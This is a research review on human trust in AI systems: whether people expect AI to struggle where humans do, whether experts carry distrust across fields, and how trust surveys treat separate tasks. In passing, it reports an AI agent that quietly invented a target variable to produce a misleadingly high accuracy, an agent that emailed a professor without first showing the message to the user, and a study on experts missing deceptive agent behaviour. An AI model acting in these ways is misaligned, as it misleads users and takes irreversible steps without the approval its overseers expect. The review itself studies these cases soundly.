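| It fails an easy question | 9% | 25% |
| It fails a hard question | 27% | 34% |
| It gets an easy question right | 55% | 48% |
| It gets a hard question right | 78% | 59% |

The AI's failure on the easy task lowers the user's expectation almost twice as much as its failure on the hard one. The user is right to react this way if the AI does struggle where humans struggle. If its errors are unrelated to how hard humans find a task, both failures are equally informative and should lower the user's expectation by the same amount.

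### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each question was for humans by the share of online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, and its success on a question was essentially unrelated to how hard humans found it.

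In the experiment, 911 people each tried ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in a question's difficulty for humans, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6 to 7 points for the person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

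On average they put ChatGPT's accuracy at 80%, close to the true 82%, so their trust was well calibrated overall. But their estimates explained only 0.2% of the variation in which questions it got right, compared with 39% for humans. (This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because ChatGPT answered each question once, while the human figure averages many people's answers.)

People may project fully onto ChatGPT despite the weaker slope, if they think of it as an excellent mathematics student. Difficulty matters less for such a student, who does well on easy and hard questions alike. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about the human's performance, estimates for the human fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

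Participants also estimated the chance of success on one hard question, saw an answer to a different question, and then revised their estimate. When ChatGPT got the other question right, they raised their estimate by about 13 points more if that question was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. When ChatGPT got it wrong, they lowered their estimate by only about 5 points more if it was easy than if it was hard.

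Part of the 13 points may come from similarity. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that participants always had to predict a hard question, so success on another hard question resembled it more closely than success on an easy one. Similarity can't explain the smaller effect, which was found with failures. Failure on a hard question lowered estimates less than failure on an easy one, even though it was more similar to the predicted question. The failures are therefore cleaner evidence of projection, though the effect is modest.

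### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing use

Suppose people get 78% of easy questions and 23% of hard ones right, while an AI gets 66% of both. The best policy is to use the AI only for the hard questions, which gives an average accuracy of 72%. Using it for everything gives 66%, and never using it gives 50.5%.

A user who judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans can't settle on the best policy. The table shows what such a user would conclude using the logistic formula, a common way of relating ability and difficulty in test scoring.

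| Uses the AI for | Conclusion about the AI | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions only | It would get 96% of easy ones right, and people get 78% | Uses it for both |
| Easy questions only | It would get 14% of hard ones right, and people get 23% | Stops using it |
| Both | It gets 90% of easy ones and 42% of hard ones right | Keeps using it for both |
| Neither | No evidence either way | May never start |

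Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable. A choice is stable if it looks best given the user's belief, and that belief fits the results as well as the user's mistaken model allows (a Berk–Nash equilibrium). In the third row, the user sees the AI score 66% on both kinds of question but can't believe that an AI is equally good at both, so they adopt the single level of ability that fits best. A real user might instead count the errors on each kind.

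Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people and the same accuracy rates. Participants saw 30 easy and 30 hard questions, chose either the AI or a random person to answer each one, and learned whether the answer was right. They then made one final choice of who should answer ten more questions of each kind. For half of the participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and text that appeared as if someone were typing it. For the rest, it was a "black box", which the researchers described in neutral language to discourage projection.

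With Morgan, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds of question, compared with 15% with the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard questions, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Even with Morgan, most participants chose a policy that the theorem rules out for anyone who fully projects, so they either didn't project fully or had seen enough results to overcome the projection.

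The improvement in the best choice is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 35 percentage points and it did not appear in an earlier sample of 309 people, although the black box reduced full adoption there too. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in the earlier sample misjudged which questions were harder for humans, so for the second sample they labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results.

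It's also unclear whether the black-box description reduced full adoption by reducing projection. After the 60 questions, people in the Morgan group put the AI's accuracy at 71% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, so on average they had learned that questions hard for humans were no harder for the AI. But they put human accuracy on easy questions at 72%, about the same as the AI's. The black-box group put the AI at 61% on easy questions and humans at 69%. The neutral description may therefore have reduced full adoption by lowering people's opinion of the AI.

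Dreyfuss and Raux partly checked for this by controlling for what participants believed before the first question, which hardly changed the difference in full adoption. They don't report controlling for beliefs at the end. Another result fits their own explanation better. In the earlier sample, people who ended up rating Morgan 10 points higher on easy questions rated it 2.6 points higher on hard ones, compared with 0.7 points for the black box. That difference could be due to chance.

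### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

People may also judge a mistake by whether a person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked, so it typically fails by giving a sound answer to the wrong question. When two parents asked for the best car seat, one got advice on where to install a car seat and the other got advice on baby-food brands. Both answers were useless, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

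The researchers recruited 905 people who had young children, were expecting a baby or were trying to conceive. Everyone saw the same three useful answers and then two useless ones, which were relatively human-like mistakes for half of the participants and stranger mistakes for the rest. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. After the human-like mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% after the stranger ones (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used it.

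This is good evidence that people react to the kind of mistake and not just to its consequences. In some pairs the strange answers were slightly less useful (for the car seats, an average of 1.24 out of 5 against 1.41), but Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for that. They didn't directly test projected difficulty, though, because they varied how human-like the errors were, not how easy the questions were.

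It also doesn't show that the stronger reaction was unreasonable. Most of Dewey's answers are useful, so someone who gave up on it after two strange mistakes probably missed out on useful answers. But participants had seen only five answers, and a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food could well misread other questions too. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that when people know little about how an AI works, projecting from what they know about humans could be entirely rational.

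### Easy and hard diagrams

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than mistakes on hard ones, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. In their experiment, they randomly placed the tool's errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants later bid an average of 23 cents to use the tool after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

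The adjusted difference was about 1 cent, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 3 cents, so a modest effect is still possible. Two extra errors lowered bids by 2 to 3 cents, so making the errors on easy diagrams could matter as much as making two more errors. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents.

The average bid could also hide changes in how much people bid for each type of diagram. Participants bid on eight new diagrams, some simple and some complex. Someone who has learned that the tool fails at simple diagrams but handles complex ones should bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, and these changes would partly cancel out in the average. Analyzing the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether this happened.

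Easy errors did have a slightly worse effect than hard ones on how useful participants thought AI was to them (p = 0.036). An exploratory analysis also suggests that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This second result is less convincing than it looks because one of the subgroup comparisons has a standard error of about 1 cent, the same as the main comparison of all 577 people, even though it involves fewer than about 100. The analysis may have treated several bids from one person as if they came from different people.

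Anthis and colleagues explain the main result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's successes and failures match what the user expected. Clarity is how sure the user is about what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it does superhuman arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it does.

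In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams matched people's expectations less well than errors on complex ones, but both patterns were about equally clear. Participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, or in reverse order, and then a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suspect that unclear patterns would reduce reliance more than unexpected ones, but they didn't vary clarity to test this. They propose doing so by linking errors to details users would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or by making errors at random.

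Differences between the experiments may explain why easy mistakes mattered more in one than in the other. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single answer before revising their belief, so they had to rely on a general rule about what it meant. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw ten results and had less need for such a rule. The gap in difficulty was also much larger in mathematics, where fewer than 10% of people failed the typical easy question and around 80% failed the typical hard one. The hardest diagrams shown in the first phase had only seven boxes, so most people could presumably have drawn them with a little more time. Participants in the diagram experiment also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids depended partly on how confident they were in doing that.

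### Do current models fail where people fail?

Whether projection misleads people depends on the AI, and ChatGPT 3.5 was only one example even in its day. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that questions that were easy for people were also easier for language models. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said in Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that the mismatch between models' performance and people's sense of difficulty is a main concern about reliability.

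Within one kind of task, human difficulty can still be a useful guide to where current models struggle. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models on 200 puzzles in which three clues point to one Dutch word. Three people tried each puzzle. The table shows how often two OpenAI models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
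|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 78.9% | 95.3% |

The newer model solved most of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, so human failure no longer implies AI failure. But its error rate on those puzzles was almost six times as high as on the ones that all three people solved. The puzzles that nobody solved made up about a fifth of the total and accounted for about half of the model's errors. On a linear fit, the model's accuracy falls by about 2 points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty, not far from the 3-point fall that people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics. Someone who expected GPT-5.6 Sol to struggle where people struggle would therefore be roughly right about these puzzles.

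Similarly, *RIDE* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on mathematics problems that people rated as harder, but with many exceptions (the rank correlation between rated difficulty and model accuracy was −0.52).

How hard a task is for people predicts how hard it is for AI much less well across different kinds of task than within one kind. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people and to three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text the models generated while reasoning. Within each kind of puzzle, people and models mostly agreed on which ones were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When they pooled all five kinds, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32.

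The reversal came mainly from arithmetic and mazes. Arithmetic puzzles took people the most effort and the models the least. Mazes took the models the most effort but were easier than average for people. A user who assumes that the same puzzles are hard for people and models would correctly guess which of two mazes is harder for a model, but would wrongly expect arithmetic to be harder for it than mazes.

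These results concern effort rather than errors, since both people and models could solve the puzzles reliably. Human and model effort don't always match, even within one kind of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match on problems that ask for the most plausible explanation, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words.

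The clearest mismatch between human and AI errors comes from vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 17 visual tasks, such as counting connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite being strong at reasoning and coding. Newer models may do better, but in mid-2026 a user would have been wrong to assume that a capable coding assistant could also do these visual tasks that people find easy.

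Models and people don't always find the same tasks difficult. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, but the lack of an entry made little difference to people. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic grading, student answers that human graders disagreed about were not reliably harder for language models to grade. Users rarely know about these differences, so they can't easily correct for them.

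Projection is therefore most likely to mislead people when they move from one kind of task to another. Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Anthis and colleagues tested this. Researchers could do so by showing people an AI failing at either an easy or a hard visual puzzle, then measuring whether they still let it write code.

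## Does expertise in one field change reliance on a chatbot outside it?

People who can't check a chatbot's answer may judge it by how hard the question would be for a person. Experts can judge answers better in their own field, because they can recognise many of the wrong ones. A pharmacist who asks about drug interactions will notice errors that most people would miss. The same pharmacist may then ask about tenancy law, knowing no more about it than anyone else.

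Researchers have mostly compared experts with novices on the same task, such as pharmacists and non-pharmacists on questions about drugs. These comparisons can show how expertise affects trust within a field, but not whether that trust carries over to other fields. Comparing the same pharmacists' trust in answers about drugs and about tenancy law would be more useful. The most direct test would vary how many errors pharmacists find in the drug answers, then measure their trust in the legal ones.

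### An idea from a speech about newspapers

One well-known prediction is that the errors would not affect trust in the legal answers. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" in a speech about the media. He described a reader who finds many mistakes in a newspaper article on a familiar subject, then turns the page and reads about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton named the effect after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it, and joked that a famous name would make it sound more important.

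Crichton had no data, and told his audience that the speech would be "a series of bald assertions". He also thought the effect was limited to the media. In ordinary life, he argued, people soon discount everything they hear from someone who consistently lies or exaggerates. A chatbot covers many subjects like a newspaper but answers in one voice like a person, so it isn't obvious whether people would judge it as they judge the media or as they judge a person.

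Commentators, including Nielsen in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, have since applied the idea to AI, but as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have tested it with chatbots.

### Experts and novices on the same task

Experts' trust can depend on errors that novices don't notice. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a simulated AI's identification. Of the 40 identifications, 19 were right. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. Some participants saw all the right identifications first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

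The order made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way. The experienced participants who saw the errors first trusted it least. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust rose slightly when the system improved. One noticed the improvement but had found the early mistakes "too scandalous". Of the 28 experienced participants who saw the right answers first, 21 said their trust started high and then fell.

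The difference in average trust comes partly from the method. Someone who kept a perfect count of the right answers would average about 80% across the eight ratings if those answers came first, and about 17% if they came last. Participants' final accuracy estimates are better evidence of a lasting first impression, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Among experienced participants, those who had seen the right answers first still gave significantly higher estimates.

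The study's design may also partly explain the novices' high trust. Each picture highlighted the body parts an entomologist would use to identify the animal, even when the name was wrong. The instructions advised people to consult these highlights if they didn't recognise the animal.

Experts can also discount advice before they see any errors. Logg and colleagues (2019) gave 70 US national-security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four problems. Participants made an estimate, saw advice from either a person or an algorithm, and made a second estimate. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the public did (d = 0.60), heavily discounting it whether it came from a person or an algorithm. Members of the public gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's.

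Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals less accurate, because members of the public forecast better than the professionals after both saw the algorithm's advice. But there were only three forecasts, and the advice on one was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to something that happened. Across all three, the advice had an average error score of 0.68, while someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50 (lower is better). These forecasts are therefore a poor test of whether the experts should have relied more on the advice.

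Experts don't always give AI lower marks. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, a study of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, specialists gave an average rating of 4.32 out of 5, and other clinicians gave 3.95. These averages combine answers from ChatGPT and from people, so they don't show how either group rated ChatGPT alone. But they suggest that knowledge can help people recognise good answers as well as bad ones.

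### Being an expert, feeling like one and being able to check

Nourani and colleagues defined expertise by training, but *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) used people's ratings of their own financial expertise. Such self-ratings are a reasonable guide to knowledge on average. In *ExPerT* (2026), people who called themselves proficient or expert in chemistry averaged 7.3 out of 9 on a quiz, compared with 5.1 for self-described novices. But confident people may reject advice even when their confidence isn't justified.

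Wolczynski and colleagues mainly studied AI that sometimes declines to answer, but their comparison group received advice on every decision. Participants never learned whether the advice was right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted it less often over time, even though all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. A pharmacist could therefore stop using a chatbot for drug questions without ever catching an error, and may then have no distrust to carry over to other tasks.

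Actual knowledge also affects how people work with AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an AI agent for 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The group included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists.

The dataset did not record who had left, so when the agent was given the task in a single prompt, it made up a substitute from other columns and then predicted it from those same columns. The resulting accuracy of around 90% looked impressive but was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 solutions contained this mistake. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned its assumptions, while novices more often left important decisions to the agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the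 task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution.

Knowledge is less useful when people cannot check the details. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026), participants at every level of knowledge relied on the model's analysis to reach their conclusions. They had no separate tool to check its calculations, which may explain why the experts behaved like everyone else. *Are You Sure?* (2026) even found that domain experts were less likely to notice deceptive behaviour by AI agents.

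Researchers can also give people part of an expert's advantage, as the two-crop experiment did with a rule of thumb for the easy crop. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did it by revealing the right answers. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. The questions were hard enough that students choosing between two options in an earlier test got only 47% right.

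When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed consistently accurate chatbots 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, conversation did not help them tell accurate chatbots from wrong ones, and the wrong chatbots persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate ones.

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about tenancy law is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback. Few of the chatbot's legal errors will be obvious to the pharmacist, so its accuracy on questions about drugs may be the best evidence available about its legal answers.

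### The same person inside and outside their field

Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the user's occupation. The designers in their study were doing such a task, but the researchers did not also observe them using the agent for design, so it is unclear whether the designers delegate more outside their field or delegate a lot in any field.

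*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) comes closer to answering this question because it asked the same people about both kinds of subject. Half of the 30 participants were students of chemical or environmental engineering, and the rest were students in other fields. Everyone gave an opinion on four chemistry-related topics, such as carcinogenic chemicals, and four others, such as banning TikTok. They then read five short texts on each topic, some written by AI and some by people, and could change their opinions. For half of the topics, the researchers later swapped the labels identifying each text's source.

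Participants changed their opinions less often on the chemistry topics. Those without the relevant training found the material hard to reason about, and tended to rely on its conclusions and keep their first opinion. Participants found texts labeled as AI as helpful as those labeled as human.

The difference between topics may have nothing to do with expertise, because people could hold firmer views about toxic chemicals than about TikTok. To isolate the effect of expertise, we'd need to know whether the gap between topics was larger or smaller for the engineers than for the other students. Even that comparison wouldn't test Gell-Mann amnesia. Li and colleagues removed factual errors from all the texts, so the engineers had none to catch. Opinions about a ban also have no correct answer, so they can't show whether relying on the text was wise.

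Logg and colleagues' experiment also allows this comparison, because two of its four problems were geopolitical forecasts, which the professionals knew about, while the others concerned Tesla's sales and the weight of a person in a photograph. If the professionals had discounted advice only in their own field, they should have treated advice on the other two problems much as the public did. But the main analysis combines all four problems, so we can't tell from the overall difference between the groups whether they did.

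*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* surveyed 77 computer science students and 38 students from other fields and found similar overall trust in the two groups (3.29 and 3.11 out of 5, p = 0.31). Proofreading and writing were the only tasks for which the computer science students trusted ChatGPT more. This might mean people trust it more where they know less, since the comparison group included humanities students, who probably have more practice judging prose. But the difference might also be due to chance, because the survey asked about many tasks.

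(Knowing how AI works is a different kind of expertise. Students who said they understood language models trusted ChatGPT less, whereas AI literacy went with higher initial beliefs about accuracy in the three-task experiment.)

### What experts might do after finding errors

Suppose researchers show pharmacists either sound or faulty chatbot answers about drugs, then let them hand over questions on tenancy law to the chatbot. Suppose also that other people who know equally little about the law hand over 60% of the legal questions. The table uses invented figures to show how three possible responses would differ.

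| How pharmacists respond | Legal questions handed over after sound drug answers | After faulty drug answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust spreads to other fields | 60% | 45% |
| Distrust stays in their own field | 60% | 60% |
| They overrate their own legal judgement | 40% | 40% |

The middle row shows Gell-Mann amnesia. In the last row, the pharmacists use the chatbot too little for legal questions whether or not they have seen its errors. Real people could combine these responses, for example by handing over 40% of legal questions after sound answers and 30% after faulty ones.

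Mars (2026) gives the most detailed defence of the idea that experts overrate themselves outside their own field, in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*. Mars argues that experts stay confident when a problem resembles those in their field but works differently, and that they can then do worse than novices. Shared vocabulary makes the change of field easy to miss, and slow feedback stops experts from correcting themselves. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

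If Mars is right, a pharmacist should be more overconfident about veterinary medicine than about tenancy law. That overconfidence could lower or raise reliance on a chatbot. The pharmacist might reject a correct answer about a dog's medicine, or accept a wrong one because it would be right for a human patient.

Watching how experts normally use chatbots can't show which response is most common, because sensible behaviour can look like amnesia. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 drug questions and 20 of 100 legal questions wrong. A pharmacist recognises 18 of the drug errors but only 5 of the legal ones, so the chatbot appears to be 82% accurate on drugs and 95% accurate on law. If the pharmacist doesn't allow for unnoticed errors, they will trust the chatbot more on law without having forgotten anything.

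Whether the pharmacist should use the chatbot also depends on their own ability. Suppose they expect it to be 80% accurate in both fields, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.3, and then learn that it is only 50% accurate on drugs. By the earlier formula, their estimate for law should fall to 80 − 0.3 × 30 = 71%. If they would get 90% of the drug questions and 50% of the legal ones right on their own, they should stop using the chatbot for drugs but keep using it for law. Their trust in its legal answers has fallen by nine points, as it should, though an observer might call their continued use amnesia.

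Experts probably ask harder questions in their own field than outside it. A chatbot that gets a pharmacist's question about a rare drug interaction wrong may still explain a standard tenancy agreement well, so the pharmacist has less reason to distrust it on the agreement than if both questions were equally specialised.

A good experiment would therefore measure people's beliefs about the chatbot's accuracy as well as their choices, and would use questions of similar difficulty. It could recruit pharmacists and lawyers and give everyone questions on both drugs and law. The chatbot would make errors only on drugs for half of each profession, and only on law for the other half. Each subject would then be familiar to one profession and unfamiliar to the other, which would help separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the subject. The experiment would also need a group that saw no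 errors, to measure how much experts rely on their own judgement from the start.

### Which response seems most likely?

Experts who distrust a chatbot in their own field probably distrust it somewhat in other fields too, but less. In the earlier experiments on mathematics and trivia and on two crops, errors on one task often led participants to bet or delegate less on another, though the drop was smaller than on the task with the errors. Those participants weren't professionals, but the researchers showed them the errors, and being able to recognize errors is the most relevant advantage an expert has.

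The participants are an imperfect match for real experts because they also received feedback on the second task. A pharmacist usually gets little feedback on legal answers, so distrust from the drug questions could last longer. Another result from the two-crop experiment looks more like amnesia, since errors on the easy crop, for which people had a useful rule, did not consistently make them delegate the hard one less.

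There is less evidence that overconfidence makes experts rely too little on chatbots outside their field. The national-security professionals discounted advice before seeing any errors, as we would expect if they were overconfident, but they may have done so mostly on the geopolitical questions.

People differ in how much they say a chatbot's errors changed their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering hallucinations (content the model had made up) had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor decrease, and 31% reported a significant loss. One postgraduate in the ChatGPT survey found that references the chatbot had supplied did not exist, and decided not to trust it for "more complex situations".

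A participant in the hallucination study described the opposite of Gell-Mann amnesia, saying they "would never trust ChatGPT" on important, complex questions, especially in areas where they had no knowledge. But people may not follow such rules in practice. Ma and colleagues found that professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

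## Should trust be measured overall or task by task?

Researchers have to measure trust task by task to find out whether it carries over. For example, to learn whether an assistant's errors about drugs change a pharmacist's trust in its legal answers, they have to ask about the two subjects separately. Most trust questionnaires ask about "the system", so people who use a general-purpose assistant must decide which of its tasks they are rating. An overall score can still help to show who trusts an assistant more.

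### What the questionnaires ask

One of the most widely used scales, from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), has people rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system". Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 statements, such as "I can rely on the system", and has separate questions about the developers' intentions and the person's general propensity to trust. Neither questionnaire mentions a specific task.

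Some newer studies only replace "the system" with the name of an AI. Participants in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) rated statements such as "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), which is mainly about dependence on language models, measures trust in a person's "primary LLM" (large language model) with eight items. The items cover factual accuracy and the security of personal data, and the answers add up to one score from 0 to 80. Someone who trusts the model's facts but not its data security can therefore get the same score as someone with the opposite view.

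Researchers have also written new scales for language models. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, tested eight statements on American users and kept six, including "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". They dropped the only statement about how competently LLMs perform "the tasks", because it didn't clearly belong to either of the two kinds of trust they were measuring, though they note that trust might change with context.

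Scale developers usually keep statements whose ratings correlate across people. If some people trusted an assistant only with grammar and others only with code, ratings of a statement about grammar alone would probably correlate weakly with the rest. High internal consistency therefore doesn't show that people trust an assistant equally on every task.

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, interviewed 68 students and teachers and found that trust differed between tasks. One person trusted AI for practical help with work but not for news, and another worried much less about accuracy in fiction than in news. Yet their ten-item scale is almost entirely general, with statements such as "Generative AI tools have powerful capabilities", although one item mentions counselling and comfort. Lai and colleagues argue that the stakes of a task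 affect when people act on their trust, but are not a separate part of trust itself.

Three of their ten items can also raise the trust score of people who currently trust generative AI tools very little. For example, such a person may agree that "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs."

### Which task do people have in mind?

In the worked example at the start, the assistant was right on 95% of A requests and 40% of B requests. Suppose three users trust it at the following levels, as percentages.

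| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on A | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Trust on B | 40 | 95 | 67.5 |
| Overall score, if they average the two | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Overall score, if they think of their commonest task, A | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |
| Overall score, if they think of their latest task, B | 40 | 95 | 67.5 |

If everyone averages their trust across tasks, the three users look identical. But Ana's trust exactly matches the assistant's accuracy on each task, while Ben trusts it more on the task it does worse. As in the earlier example, Ana hands over only task A and gets 77.5% of all requests right, while Ben hands over only task B and gets 50% right.

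An overall score can also change when a user's trust in the assistant on each task has not. If Ana always answers based on her latest task, her score will be 95 after a session on A and 40 after a session on B. A researcher could mistake the drop for a collapse in trust.

When people rate their overall trust, they may be answering for the latest task, since overall trust in the household robot and the self-driving car mostly followed trust in the kind of task people had just watched. The 115 students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, who already knew the chatbot, don't seem to have answered this way. Their overall trust averaged about 3.2 out of 5, higher than the average for any of the 11 tasks they rated, which ranged from 2.19 for finding references to 3.05 for summarising. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the overall and task scales had different labels.

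Students used ChatGPT most for summarising and coding, but their trust in it for those tasks was almost unrelated to their overall trust (correlations of −0.04 and 0.09). Trust in it for finding references had the strongest correlation with overall trust, at 0.31. The study interprets this as a sign of over-reliance, because ChatGPT was known to invent references. But with 115 students, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so finding references may have ranked above problem-solving (0.24) and information gathering (0.23) by chance.

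The students don't seem to have arrived at their overall trust by averaging their trust on the 11 tasks either. If they had, the correlations between overall trust and trust on each task would average at least 1/√11, or about 0.30, unless people who trusted ChatGPT more on one task tended to trust it less on others. The actual average is 0.12. Random error in a single overall question would lower the correlations, but probably not by that much.

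### Splitting the variation

A researcher who asks every person about every task can split the variation in their ratings into three parts. The person part is how far someone's average rating is from the average of all ratings, and the task part is how far a task's average is from it. The rest is the interaction between person and task:

interaction = rating − person's average − task's average + overall average.

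In the table of three users, every person's average and every task's average is 67.5. The interaction for Ana's rating of task A is 95 − 67.5 − 67.5 + 67.5 = 27.5. All the variation is interaction, so an overall score based on averages captures none of it.

| Largest share of the variation | What it would mean | What an overall average would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Some people trust the assistant more on every task | Very little |
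| Tasks | People agree about which tasks to trust it with | Differences between tasks |
| Interaction | People disagree about which tasks to trust it with | Most of what distinguishes one person from another |

If each person rates each task only once, researchers can't distinguish the interaction between person and task from careless or random answers. They can separate the two by asking each question more than once.

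None of these shares measures carry-over. A large person share could come from trust spreading between tasks or from general optimism, and a large task share doesn't rule out carry-over.

### Twenty students and an agent

The July 2026 study *Assistant or Actor?* measured the same people's trust on several tasks. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails. The agent found a payment deadline in a folder, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which file to submit for an assignment. After each task, the students rated their trust from 1 to 5, and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

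The students agreed only slightly about which tasks deserved more trust, and considerably more about when the agent should ask first. The study measured agreement between their task rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. W was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for wanting to give approval, which implies an average correlation between two students' rankings of about 0.16 for trust and 0.41 for approval.

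Kendall's W uses only the order in which each student ranks the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much students differ in their overall trust. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, differences between tasks account for roughly 12% of the variation in trust ratings and 30% in approval ratings. The rest combines overall differences between students, differences in how individual students responded to particular tasks, and random error, in unknown proportions. Students may therefore still have differed greatly in how much they trusted the agent in general.

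Almost all of the difference between tasks came from the email, which the agent had sent without showing it to the students first. Students gave the email an average approval rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks, and trusted the agent least on it. They also rated it the least successful task (3.70, compared with 4.30 to 4.80), so their lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the work.

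The study suggests the result arose because the email reached another person and couldn't be unsent, whereas students could still check the file before submitting it. High stakes alone don't explain the result, because the file check had the highest stakes by design and the lowest approval rating.

### Why differences between tasks don't rule out carry-over

People can trust an assistant differently on two tasks even if they think it is equally competent at both. Suppose a student believes that an agent does any task well 90% of the time. They would let it make their schedule at a 60% success rate but would want 95% before letting it email a professor. They will probably report more trust in its scheduling than in its emailing.

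Suppose the agent makes a bad schedule, and the student's estimate of its chance of doing a task well falls to 80% for every task. The loss of trust has carried over completely, but the student will still let the agent plan schedules and still won't let it send emails. Their behaviour doesn't show the carry-over because neither decision was close to changing. To detect it, a researcher would need to ask people how likely the agent is to do each task well, or choose tasks that people are undecided about giving it.

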